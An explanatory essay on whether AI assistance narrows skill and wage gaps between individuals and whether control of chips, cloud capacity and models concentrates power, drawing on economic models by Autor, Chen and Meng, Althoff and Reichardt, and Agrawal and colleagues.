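# Does AI assistance make individuals more equal, and does that spread or concentrate power?

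## What equal capability and concentrated power mean

AI assistance is the use of artificial intelligence to help people with their work. It now relies mainly on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it. Since the early 2020s, economists have studied how this help affects differences between people. In a 2026 GeekWire column, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cites a much-discussed early result from a Fortune 500 firm that gave its customer-support agents an AI tool. Productivity rose 15% on average. Most of the gain came from the newest and least skilled agents, while the most experienced agents improved little. The tool was from 2020 and 2021 and used GPT-3-generation technology, far weaker than anything on sale in late 2026.

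A handful of firms make the chips, run the data centres and train the leading models, and nearly everyone else rents access. The same technology can therefore bring a novice close to an expert's level and leave both dependent on the same few companies. Some people see AI as an equaliser, and others think it could produce an oligarchy. They disagree partly because the evidence is patchy and partly because they use "equal" and "power" to mean several different things.

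### Gaps between people

Assisted performance is what a person achieves with an AI tool, and unassisted performance is what the same person achieves without it. A person's assisted performance can improve greatly while their unassisted performance stays the same, much as a driver who uses satellite navigation can cross a strange city every day without learning the streets. Levelling means that the performance gap between weaker and stronger people shrinks when both use AI, so it refers only to assisted performance.

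The gap between two people's output can be relative (the ratio) or absolute (the difference), and a tool can change one without changing the other. Suppose a novice closes 4 support cases a day and an expert closes 8. A tool that adds 4 cases to each brings them to 8 and 12, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5 but leaves the difference at 4 cases. A tool that doubles the output of both leaves the ratio at 2 but widens the difference to 8 cases. Workers on piece rates will notice the absolute gap in their pay, whereas an employer deciding whether the expert is worth a higher wage compares ratios.

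The same AI tool can help two people unequally because it can complement some skills, making them more valuable, and substitute for others, making them less needed. It can do both to the same person. A program that drafts legal letters substitutes for fluent drafting but may complement the ability to see what the client's trouble really is. That ability is part of domain expertise, which is understanding of the problem as distinct from skill in carrying out the steps. The effect also depends on how many of the steps the person still performs. An AI assistant answers or suggests while the person does the work, whereas an AI agent carries out a chain of steps by itself from an instruction. Findings about assistants may not hold for agents.

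### The chain from chips to users

In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) divide the supply chain into five layers. From the bottom up, these are chips; data centres and cloud services; training data and the tools for handling it; models; and the applications through which most users reach a model. Compute means the specialised chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run a model, and hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies that own most of it. A model provider develops a model and sells or grants access to it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date.

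A firm far up this chain can have leverage over everyone below it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) states the principle that whoever controls an input no one else can supply controls the output that requires it. This leverage seldom works through price, because a single upstream input makes up only a small part of the final product's cost. Buyers can therefore absorb a higher price, but losing the input would stop them from making the product.

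Chipmakers decide which data-centre companies get chips, how many, and on what conditions. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, reportedly told foreign cloud companies in November 2026 to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally and closely monitors how many chips each cloud customer receives, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*.

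Data-centre companies decide how much capacity a model provider gets and for how long. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them on hardware belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market prospectus lists at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases, much of which it must pay for however little customers use Claude. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX. Either party can end that agreement on 90 days' notice, though neither can give notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a consultancy's comparison of the two companies' filings. The clause gives SpaceX leverage over Anthropic, but Anthropic is reportedly SpaceX's largest customer, so each depends on the other.

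Model providers decide what others may build with their models. In June 2025, after news that OpenAI planned to buy the coding application Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's access to its Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also blamed a shortage of computing capacity, a constraint from further up the supply chain. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Anthropic blocked xAI, a rival developer, from using Claude through the coding editor Cursor.

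Users at the end of the chain face prices, usage limits and sometimes tiered access, in which a provider decides which version of a model each user gets, if any, based on who they are. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from powering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw and told users to pay for that separately. A month later, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic allowed the tools again but metered their use with separate credits, and OpenAI began courting heavy users annoyed by the limits. Users who can switch to a competitor have some leverage over a provider. They can also switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission, though running it still requires access to chips.

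In practice, one company often works in several layers. Frost and colleagues find that the big listed American AI firms each worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Many of them sell a layer's product to others while also using it themselves. Such a company supplies its own competitors and can set the terms on which they get what they need.

### Power, income and markets

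*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration then means that fewer people hold a growing share of the ability to decide outcomes for others, and that the rest have less chance to object or to reverse the decision. This loss of recourse matters as much as the growing share. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, concentrated power does most harm where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. They may still be unable to do these things even when another product is on the market.

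For the extreme case Stead and Hobbs set a high bar, with three components.

- **Acquisition.** AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain the power. They might have sole use of the best models, because their lead grew slowly, because AI that improves itself opened a sudden gap, or because they hacked or seized the systems. They might have hardware that others lack. Or they might have the same AI as everyone else and some other asset that makes it worth more to them.
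- **Disempowerment.** The group must use the power to disempower a majority of people, whether through politics, the economy, armed force or control over what people know and believe.
- **Entrenchment.** The result must be something nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Leaders have always needed officials, soldiers and workers, who could refuse. If AI does their jobs, that check weakens. A society may also come to depend on AI systems to which it has no alternative.

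By this standard, the Windsurf affair was an exercise of power, but far from an extreme one, because Windsurf kept some Claude capacity through third parties and could offer its users other companies' models.

Much of the public argument conflates income, market power and political power, which can change independently. Income is the money people receive. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers. Political power is the ability to shape rules that bind everyone. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal rightly list income distribution and decision-making power as separate research challenges in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025).

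Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how far control of a company can be separated from rights to its profits. A single share, which a company of the seven co-founders will hold, carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters but no economic rights. Another class, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes. A further class allows a trust whose trustees have no financial interest to choose a majority of the board.

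High revenue doesn't prove market power either. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, but many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Concentration is also an imperfect guide, because, as economists have long warned, high concentration may only mean that efficient firms won customers. Akimitsu scores each layer on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and the machines that print leading-edge chips score 10,000. Market power depends on whether buyers can substitute something else, and buyers of advanced packaging and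 chip-printing machines have few or no substitutes.

Market power can turn into political power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to gain political influence, which it can then use to protect its market. This is a tendency, so a claim that it has happened in a particular case needs its own evidence.

### Access and control

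Etzioni's GeekWire column began as a scorecard of five books and seven articles on whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy. The pessimists were writing about control, meaning who decides the terms on which AI exists and operates, while the optimists were writing about access, meaning who may use it, so they could both be right. Etzioni borrows the computer scientist Daphne Koller's comparison to a hydroelectric dam, where a few people own the turbines but anyone can plug into the grid. Likewise, anyone can use a frontier model for $20 a month, but about half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres that train them.

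The comparison with electricity makes access to AI look more secure than it is. An American electric utility generally has a legal duty to serve the customers in its territory, but a model provider doesn't, as Windsurf discovered. Whether a technology spreads or concentrates power can also change over time. Etzioni notes that the printing press broke the Church's monopoly on scripture and, four centuries later, let William Randolph Hearst build a newspaper empire.

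Even permanent and equal access to AI would not determine who benefits from it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that once many people can fully analyse the same public knowledge, capital is the remaining barrier to profiting from it, so the benefits go to whoever has the most capital. Stead and Hobbs describe a similar possibility, in which a developer makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic gain.

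### A thousand people and one owner

In an invented example, a thousand people each have a capability of 1, and one owner of AI has 100. AI then multiplies each person's capability by 10 and the owner's by 1,000.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 1 | 10 |
| The thousand people together | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The owner | 100 | 100,000 |
| Owner's share of the total | 9% | 91% |

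The people are as equal to one another as before, and each can do ten times as much. If half of them had started at 0.5 and half at 1.5, and AI had brought them all to 10, the gap between them would have vanished, but their total would still be 10,000 and the owner would still hold 91%. The owner's share depends on how much AI multiplies the owner's capability compared with theirs. Here the owner's multiplier is 100 times theirs, so the owner goes from a tenth of their combined capability to ten times it. If AI had multiplied both sides by 10, the owner's share would have stayed at 9%.

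Users can therefore be equal to one another while the gap between users and owners grows. The multipliers are made up, so they don't show whether both are actually happening. Capability may not add up in this way either. A thousand people can sometimes organise to stop an opponent more capable than any of them, but sometimes they fail to coordinate, and in an election each person's vote counts the same regardless of capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who claims concentration leads to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading powerful capabilities widely is not automatically safe, because they may be harder to monitor and govern.

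There are three competing views of what the real figures look like. The first is that AI makes people's abilities more equal and spreads opportunity, the second is that it rewards people who are already able, and the third is that equalizing ability moves income to the owners of models and compute. Their proponents disagree about who gains most from the same assistant, whether abilities remain more equal as people move to agents or stop using the tool, and whether hiring and pay become more equal too. They also disagree about whether competition and open-weight models keep control from concentrating, who can ration or withdraw the strongest models, and whether capable individuals can hold the owners to account.

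## The view that AI levels ability and spreads opportunity

The labour economist David Autor argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that expertise earns a premium only if a task needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because most adults could learn to guard a crossing and few can do a controller's job. On the optimistic view, a technology that lets more people do scarce expert work should therefore raise those people's pay, lower the price of the work and weaken existing experts' control over it.

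### Expert work without elite training

Autor draws this conclusion from the history of work. An eighteenth-century artisan had to know the steps of a craft and have the judgement to adapt them to each case. Factories broke the work into simple steps and made the artisan's skill much less valuable. As industry grew more complex, it needed machinists, typists and bookkeepers who could follow exacting rules, and their wages helped build a new middle class. Computers then followed rules more cheaply than people could. Many people who would once have become clerks or production workers instead went into cleaning, security and food service, where almost anyone can do the job and wages stay low. Doctors, lawyers and managers benefited from computers, which gathered information for them and left them more time for decisions.

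That outcome disappointed people who had expected computers to flatten hierarchies. In 2005 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web-browser company Netscape, marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge. Autor argues that the hope failed because information is only an input to decisions, and decisions stayed with a highly educated minority. AI could reverse this because it supports the decision itself. It learns from examples, so it can pick up some of the judgement that nobody could write down as rules for an ordinary program. Autor calls it an "inversion technology" because, after computers made elite judgement more valuable, AI could let people with less elite training do some of the work that doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors now reserve for themselves.

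Autor's precedent is the nurse practitioner, an American registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, which only doctors once did. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped by giving them fuller information about each patient. But the occupation exists because nurses and doctors in the 1960s set up training programmes and a certificate, and then fought the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby, over the rules on who may practise medicine. The case shows that expert work can move to a wider group, but also that the move took much more than technology. The work also moved only to people with master's degrees, whereas Autor hopes AI will improve the jobs of people who never finished college.

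Autor also doesn't expect AI to turn complete beginners into experts. Someone who has never held electrician's pliers can watch a video on replacing a fuse box, but will be in danger if their own fuse box differs from the one on screen. An electrician can use the same video safely. An experienced medical worker might learn to use a new type of catheter with guidance from AI, but an untrained adult wouldn't know what to do if the procedure went wrong. AI substitutes for the last part of training and complements the basic skills learned before it. People in the middle, who have those skills but lack the final credential, are the most likely to benefit.

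Autor says this is attainable but "not a forecast", and he describes how it could go wrong. If AI made every kind of expertise plentiful, nobody's expertise would earn a premium, and most wealth would go to the owners of AI patents. The essay is from February 2024, and its encouraging evidence comes from 2023 papers on AI assistants for coding, writing and customer support. With all of these assistants, a person still had to finish the work.

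### The same contribution for everyone

Autor's argument leaves open why one tool should help a weaker worker more than a stronger one. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, give the simplest possible answer. In their additive model, AI contributes the same amount to everyone:

assisted output = output from own skill + AI's contribution

They are thinking of someone who asks for a draft and then edits it. A novice and an expert who prompt the same model start from equally good drafts, and the expert's advantage is in editing them. Suppose a novice produces 10 without AI and an expert produces 20, and AI adds 10 to each. The last two rows of the table show what happens if AI also doubles what each person's own skill produces.

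| | Novice | Expert | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| AI adds 10 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 10 |
| AI doubles skill | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 20 |
| AI doubles skill and adds 10 | 30 | 50 | 1.67 | 20 |

As in the earlier example of support cases, the additive tool shrinks the relative gap but not the absolute one. Chen and Meng measure the relative gap with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of output divided by its average. Adding the same amount to everyone's output raises the average without changing the standard deviation, so the coefficient falls, here from 0.33 to 0.20. They admit that the mathematics is elementary. The claim that AI adds the same amount no matter who uses it still needs evidence.

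Since AI may also multiply skill, Chen and Meng write a more general version:

output = *hφ*(1 + *βA*) + *αA*

Here *h* is a person's skill, *φ* is how much the task rewards skill, and *A* is how capable the AI is. The size of the contribution that everyone shares depends on *α*, and *β* sets how strongly AI multiplies skill. They state that levelling survives if and only if

*α* / (*βφμ*) > *c*(1 + *βA*) / (1 + *c*²(1 + *βA*)²)

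where *μ* is average skill and *c* is the coefficient of variation of skill before AI. In words, the shared contribution has to be large enough compared with the multiplying effect, and how large depends on how unequal people were to begin with. From early experiments with AI assistants, Chen and Meng estimate that the shared contribution equals about 53% of what an average worker's own skill produces, and they take *c* to be 0.35. With those values the condition holds until *β* reaches about 1.10, at which point AI slightly more than doubles the output of a person's own skill.

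The condition is stricter than their output formula requires. Dividing the spread of output by its average shows that the relative gap falls as AI improves for any *α* above zero, however large *β* is, so relative levelling is hard to avoid in this model. In the last row of the table, for example, AI doubles the expert's lead, but the ratio still drops from 2.0 to 1.67. The absolute gap, which is the difference in output that a piece-rate worker would see, grows for any *β* above zero, even if the multiplying effect is slight.

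Levelling fails when the shared contribution disappears or when AI makes skill more necessary. Chen and Meng expect this on analytical tasks such as difficult medical diagnosis, complex legal strategy and the architecture of large systems, where AI would amplify the judgement of experienced practitioners. This is a difficulty for Autor, whose hopes rest on medicine and law. Both views can be right only if much of doctors' and lawyers' work is more routine than those examples, as repeat prescriptions and standard leases may well be.

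The additive model also fits poorly with the customer-support study that its proponents favour as evidence. The weakest agents gained about 35% and the best gained almost nothing. Chen and Meng regard this pattern as characteristic of an additive tool, but such a tool would have given the best agents as many extra resolved cases as the weakest. The best agents' near-zero gain suggests that the tool helps people only where they fall short.

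### Simpler tasks and narrower wage gaps

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) builds such a mechanism into a model of the whole American labour market. In the model, AI can augment a task, so that everyone does it faster; automate it, so that a machine does it; or simplify it, so that doing it well takes less skill.

Simplification reduces the productivity that workers lose by being underqualified. Althoff and Reichardt rate skills and task requirements from 1 to 7, and estimate that a worker one level short in a single skill is 4.3% less productive at the task. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, reaching about 16% at two levels and 33% at three. On a task that requires writing at level 5, a worker at level 5 loses nothing and a worker at level 3 loses about 16%. If AI lowers the requirement to level 4, the weaker writer's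 loss shrinks to about 4%, which makes that worker roughly 14% more productive than before. The gap narrows because the stronger writer gains nothing, but the stronger writer still produces more, since in the model skill also raises output in every task regardless of its requirements.

When AI reduces the skill a job requires, more people can do it well, and some leave worse-paid work to take it. Their competition holds down pay in an occupation that used to be hard to enter, and fewer people remain to compete for the jobs they left. In the model's results, architecture and engineering is one of the two groups with the largest rise in employment share and the largest fall in average wages, while building cleaning loses workers and has the largest wage increase. Wage gaps therefore narrow within and between occupations.

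AI can do all 12 of the tasks that make up a telemarketer's job, so in the model, automation sharply reduces telemarketing employment, with little change in relative pay.

To quantify this, Althoff and Reichardt combine two American data sources. O*NET, a government database, describes 19,530 tasks in 974 occupations, which they group into 93 broader ones. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 supplies test scores, jobs and wages for a cohort they follow from age 25 until 2022. No database records how much skill each task needs or how AI will change that, so they asked language models one question about each pairing of a task with one of 35 skills. Their main results use the answers of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from 2024, under three scenarios taken from a forecasting study. They consider the slow scenario the closest to what AI could do when they wrote.

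| Scenario | An example of what AI can do | Fall in the 90–10 wage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 13% |
| Moderate | Almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days | 24% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 33% |

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the moderate AI scenario lowers the 90–10 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th) from 2.96 to about 2.25. Average wages also rise by 28%, with the largest gains at the bottom and almost none at the 99th percentile. These figures come from the version of 10 June 2026. In an earlier draft from the same year, the average gain was 21%. Both versions compare a long-run economy with AI to one without it, so neither predicts wages in a particular year.

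The levelling and the wage growth come from different channels. Augmentation alone raises average wages by 22% and automation alone by 8%, but neither changes wage inequality much. Simplification accounts for nearly all of the levelling but lowers average wages by about 3%, because people who no longer face demanding tasks learn less from their work. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly, so the levelling result depends on a channel that Althoff and Reichardt measured by asking a language model how much easier AI would make each task.

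They checked those answers against the judgment of two human experts. On 200 ratings of the skills that economists' tasks require, the language models' average correlated at 0.70 with the experts' average. They also measured the use of specialised vocabulary in job advertisements. Before 2022, advertisements for the occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify most followed the same trend as the rest. Afterwards their use of specialised vocabulary kept falling, and by early 2026 it had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. We would expect this decline if AI were simplifying the work, although other things also affected hiring after 2022, and an advertisement that asks for less expertise may also offer less pay.

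In Stanford University's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world* (2026), Althoff describes the work as the "more optimistic case" and sees early signs of levelling outside the model. Althoff points to the growing number of solo entrepreneurs in the United States and to an 18-year-old high-school student in California who used a laptop to find 1.5 million previously unknown objects in space and received an informal job offer from NASA. The student's story shows that someone without credentials can now do remarkable work, but it is weak evidence of levelling because a student who does that was probably exceptional already.

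### From ability to independence

So far the argument concerns output and wages. To extend it to power, the optimists must also claim that people who can do more for themselves depend less on those who used to do it for them or used to decide whether they could do it.

In *Power to the people*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that language models reversed the usual order in which powerful technologies spread. Technologies such as electricity, computers, flight and GPS usually began with governments or armies, passed to corporations and reached individuals last, because at first they were scarce, expensive and hard to use. In his view, ordinary people have gained disproportionately from language models, while corporations and governments have been affected later and less.

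*AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (March 2026) applies the argument to employment. It holds that one person with a set of AI tools can do what once took a team of specialists, so individuals will increasingly create their own jobs instead of waiting for institutions to offer them. The gig economy had split jobs into separate tasks, and AI lets one person combine those tasks into a business. *Digital Co-Founders* (2025) describes founders who take a product from idea to launch with AI agents and no founding team, though they still have to make do with little money and time.

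The strongest form of the claim is that AI gives people more bargaining power by making them less dependent on employers and professionals. Employers and professionals have less power over people who would lose little by going without them. A tenant who can use AI to draft a passable reply to a landlord's lawyer is harder to intimidate. A programmer who could build and sell a product alone can refuse bad terms, and may get better ones without resigning. If millions of people gain such alternatives, power spreads even if most of them keep their jobs and their lawyers. Autor similarly expects AI to temper the monopoly power of doctors over medical care and of lawyers over legal documents.

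The examples support parts of this argument. *Dream machine* (2026), an account of the creative industries, reports that AI agents now do the work of the first four people that independent film-makers, songwriters and illustrators would have hired: an assistant, a scheduler, a production coordinator and someone to manage files. They do this for roughly the price of a couple of software subscriptions. A studio has less to offer an artist who already has that support. But the evidence comes from the writer's own circle, and these artists are senior people who already had plenty of creative judgement and lacked only staff. AI made them more independent, but it didn't narrow the gap between strong and weak artists or benefit the people they would otherwise have hired.

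Some barriers also have little to do with ability. Licensing rules still apply to people who could do the licensed work, so nurse practitioners needed new rules as well as better records. Other barriers may shift from employers to platforms. The independent careers in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* rely on YouTube, Substack and TikTok, so creators who no longer need an employer may need a platform to reach their audience. Large organisations can also use the same tools. *AI and the Economy* (2026) starts from the idea that firms exist because coordinating work inside them is sometimes cheaper than buying it on the market. AI makes coordination cheaper everywhere, so some firms may become smaller and more flexible while others grow because they benefit from scale. Karpathy's observation dates from April 2025, and individuals' advantage over slow-moving corporations will last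 only until those corporations catch up.

### What the view needs

The optimistic view depends on people having equal access to AI and being about equally able to use it. In the additive model, AI contributes the same amount to everyone, which can't happen if some people use better AI than others or none at all. Althoff and Reichardt's main results are likewise based on every worker adopting AI. When they add the cost of learning and reorganising, estimated from 2024 surveys of AI use at work, the slowest learners lose 28% of output and the fastest lose 22%. In the moderate scenario, the 90–10 ratio then falls by 15% instead of 24%, and the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Althoff and Reichardt expect these costs to fall as the technology matures.

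The view also holds only if AI does the tasks well and people who now earn little can take on enough of them. Chen and Meng limit their result to tasks within AI's competence, because outside it a novice who trusts bad advice can end up further behind. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from an AI policy research group, raises a wider objection to Autor. Experiments in which weaker lawyers catch up with stronger ones don't measure the gap between lawyers and cleaners, and AI may raise productivity most in occupations that already pay well. Althoff and Reichardt answer part of this objection by letting workers change occupation. But they estimate that each change is equivalent to losing 29% of a wage, and their model has no unemployment, so everyone who leaves one job finds another.

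Finally, pay has to follow performance. Althoff and Reichardt assume a perfectly competitive labour market, in which each worker's wage equals what that worker adds to the firm's revenue. A novice whose work improves must then get a rise, because a rival firm would otherwise offer one. But where few employers compete for novices, a firm can replace an expert with a novice who uses AI, pay the novice's old wage and keep the difference. Althoff and Reichardt's model also counts only wages, and they acknowledge that the owners of capital may gain more than workers do.

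## The view that AI rewards people who are already able

People who expect AI to widen gaps argue that as it takes over execution, the scarce part of most jobs will be asking for the right thing, checking the result and deciding what to do with it. An AI model can write a business plan in a minute, for example, but the user still has to know what to ask for, notice that the plan budgets for only half the going rent, and decide whether the business is worth starting. People differ a great deal in how well they do these things, so a tool that everyone has may most help those who were already good at them.

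Economists tend to group setting goals and checking output together as "judgement". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates them because AI may affect them differently. Someone who hands a task to AI still knows what they want from it, but without practice they may get worse at checking the result.

### A model of cognitive tools

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) builds a model around Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. In the model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds until they can't find anything more to improve. Opportunity judgement is the chance that they spot something to improve. Implementation skill is how much their effort then achieves. Payoff judgement is the chance that they know what to do with a successful result.

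A tool makes success more likely or easier to achieve and reduces the benefit of extra human effort, so it substitutes for implementation skill. Design software, for example, helps someone who draws badly more than someone who draws well.

Opportunity judgement, by contrast, always complements the tool. Someone who spots the next improvement half the time makes one improvement on average before failing to spot another, and someone who spots it 80% of the time makes four. If a tool adds 1 to the value of each improvement, the first person gains 1 and the second gains 4. The relative gap stays the same, but the absolute gap grows. This assumes the tool doesn't change people's ability to spot opportunities. An AI model that also suggested what to improve could raise the first person from 50% to 80% and remove the gap.

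An AI tool may be worth more or less to people with good payoff judgement than to others. A more accurate diagnosis helps a doctor who can choose a treatment much more than one who can't. But people also put in less effort when a tool helps them. If their effort falls so much that they succeed less often than before, the tool is worth less to people with good payoff judgement, because they lose the most from each failure.

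To see what this does to inequality, Agrawal and colleagues choose simple formulas for effort and success, which give

value of a person's work = *Γ* × (*α*²*Δ*²*s*/4 + *θ*/*s*)

Here *s* is implementation skill, *α* is payoff judgement, *Δ* is what an improvement is worth, *θ* is the quality of the tool, and *Γ* reflects how many improvements the person spots. The term *θ*/*s* narrows the gap between people by giving someone with half the skill twice the boost, while *Γ* widens it by multiplying everything, including the boost.

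Which effect is stronger at first depends on how people differ. The absolute gap narrows initially if

1 + (coefficient of variation of *Γ*)² < average of *s* × average of 1/*s*

If half the workers have a skill of 0.5 and half have 1, the right-hand side is 1.125, so the coefficient of variation of *Γ* must be below about 0.35. If half the workers get through one improvement and half get through four, the coefficient is 0.6, and the tool widens the gap from the start. When the condition holds, Agrawal and colleagues find that inequality follows a U-shape. It falls as the tool makes up for poor implementation, then rises as differences in judgement become the main source of inequality. The relative gap can keep shrinking for a while after the absolute gap has begun to grow.

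The formula has two weaknesses. First, under these assumptions, people reduce their effort just enough to cancel the tool's help, so nobody succeeds more often and the entire gain is saved effort. Agrawal and colleagues treat differences in the formula's value as differences in wages, but an employer has no reason to pay for effort that a worker has stopped making, unless the worker uses the spare time to do more. Second, the formula counts further savings for weak implementers after they have no effort left to save. It therefore predicts that, of two people with equal judgement, the weaker implementer overtakes the stronger. If effort stops at zero, the gap between them closes and stays closed, and any later widening has to come from differences in judgement.

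Agrawal and colleagues use the model to explain why computers widened wage gaps while early AI assistants mostly narrowed gaps within a workplace. Perhaps people differed more in the judgement that computers made valuable than in the skills computers replaced, and AI is still in its levelling phase. This is plausible, but the model could fit almost any result unless judgement is measured separately, and hardly anyone has done that. The closest attempt they cite is a 2024 paper by Roldán-Monés, who gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. If clarity is implementation and the rest is judgement, ChatGPT substituted for implementation and complemented judgement. But this is Agrawal and colleagues' interpretation, since the competition did not score judgement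 itself.

### Asking and checking

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) provides more direct evidence that people differ in how well they tell AI what to do. In its experiment, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and often depended more on who had written the instructions than on the information or code the agents shared. The paper calls the ability to instruct AI well "machine fluency".

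That makes machine fluency a source of inequality, but it may reward different people from those who did well before AI. Gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. Others may also be able to become fluent. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats expertise in using AI as a scarce skill, and in its model wage inequality rises less when the supply of that expertise is larger.

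Checking is a separate skill, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what happens when people differ in it. Workers choose how much to delegate and how hard to check. If they catch an error, they redo the task themselves. In one illustrative case, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so the success rate after delegating is

0.65 + 0.35 × (share of errors caught) × 0.75

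Someone who catches 80% of the AI's errors succeeds 86% of the time, well above their rate without AI. Someone who catches 10% succeeds about 68% of the time, which is worse than working alone. A person has to catch about 38% of the errors to do as well with AI as without it.

A worker who is bad at checking AI output may still delegate to it, even without being lazy or trusting AI too much, because delegating saves effort and the employer has more to lose from a mistake. In the model, workers do best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in checking ability can lead one worker to delegate everything while a near-identical colleague keeps working by hand. Skill may then diverge over time. In the model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people's skills cluster around one level if everyone checks equally well. But if skilled people check better, their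 effort is better targeted, so they put in more of it, and the population splits into a high-skill group and a low-skill group.

The advantage of being good at checking AI's work depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. At 65% accuracy, someone who catches every error succeeds 26 percentage points more often than someone who catches none. At 95% accuracy, the same formula gives a difference of under 4 points. Delegating without checking would then beat the worker's own 75% success rate, so even a poor checker would gain. For this view to hold as AI improves, people must keep giving it harder tasks, or the remaining errors must be serious enough to matter.

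### Why a gap can close and open again

The cognitive-tools model treats a job as one repeated activity. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) instead divides a job into tasks, which workers either do themselves or delegate to the tool. The effect on inequality depends on whether the same workers are good at each task, and on how good the tool is compared with the workers.

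Suppose two hypothetical workers, P and Q, have jobs in which output is the sum of two tasks. P has skills of 1 and 4 at these tasks, and Q has skills of 5 and 3. A tool of quality *t* can do only the first task, and each worker uses it if *t* is higher than their own skill at that task. The right-hand half of the table shows the same workers in a job where output is the product of the two tasks.

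| Tool quality | P's sum | Q's sum | Gap | P's product | Q's product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5 | 8 | Q ahead by 3 | 4 | 15 | Q ahead by 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | Q ahead by 2 | 8 | 15 | Q ahead by 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 15 | P ahead by 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | P ahead by 1 | 20 | 15 | P ahead by 5 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | P ahead by 1 | 40 | 30 | P ahead by 10 |

At first only P uses the tool, so P catches up. Once the tool reaches 5, Q uses it too. They then do equally well on the first task, and P leads because P is better at the second. If their results on the two tasks are added, the gap stays at 1. If the results are multiplied, the gap keeps growing, because each improvement in the tool makes P's advantage in the second task worth more.

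Many real jobs resemble the multiplying case, since a brilliant legal argument is worth little in a filing that misses the deadline. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker's time is fixed, so when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. But the remaining tasks aren't always the difficult ones. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that if AI does the routine part of an accounting clerk's job, fewer people qualify for the remaining work and pay can rise. If AI does the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest and pay can fall, much as in the simplified occupations that Althoff and Reichardt model.

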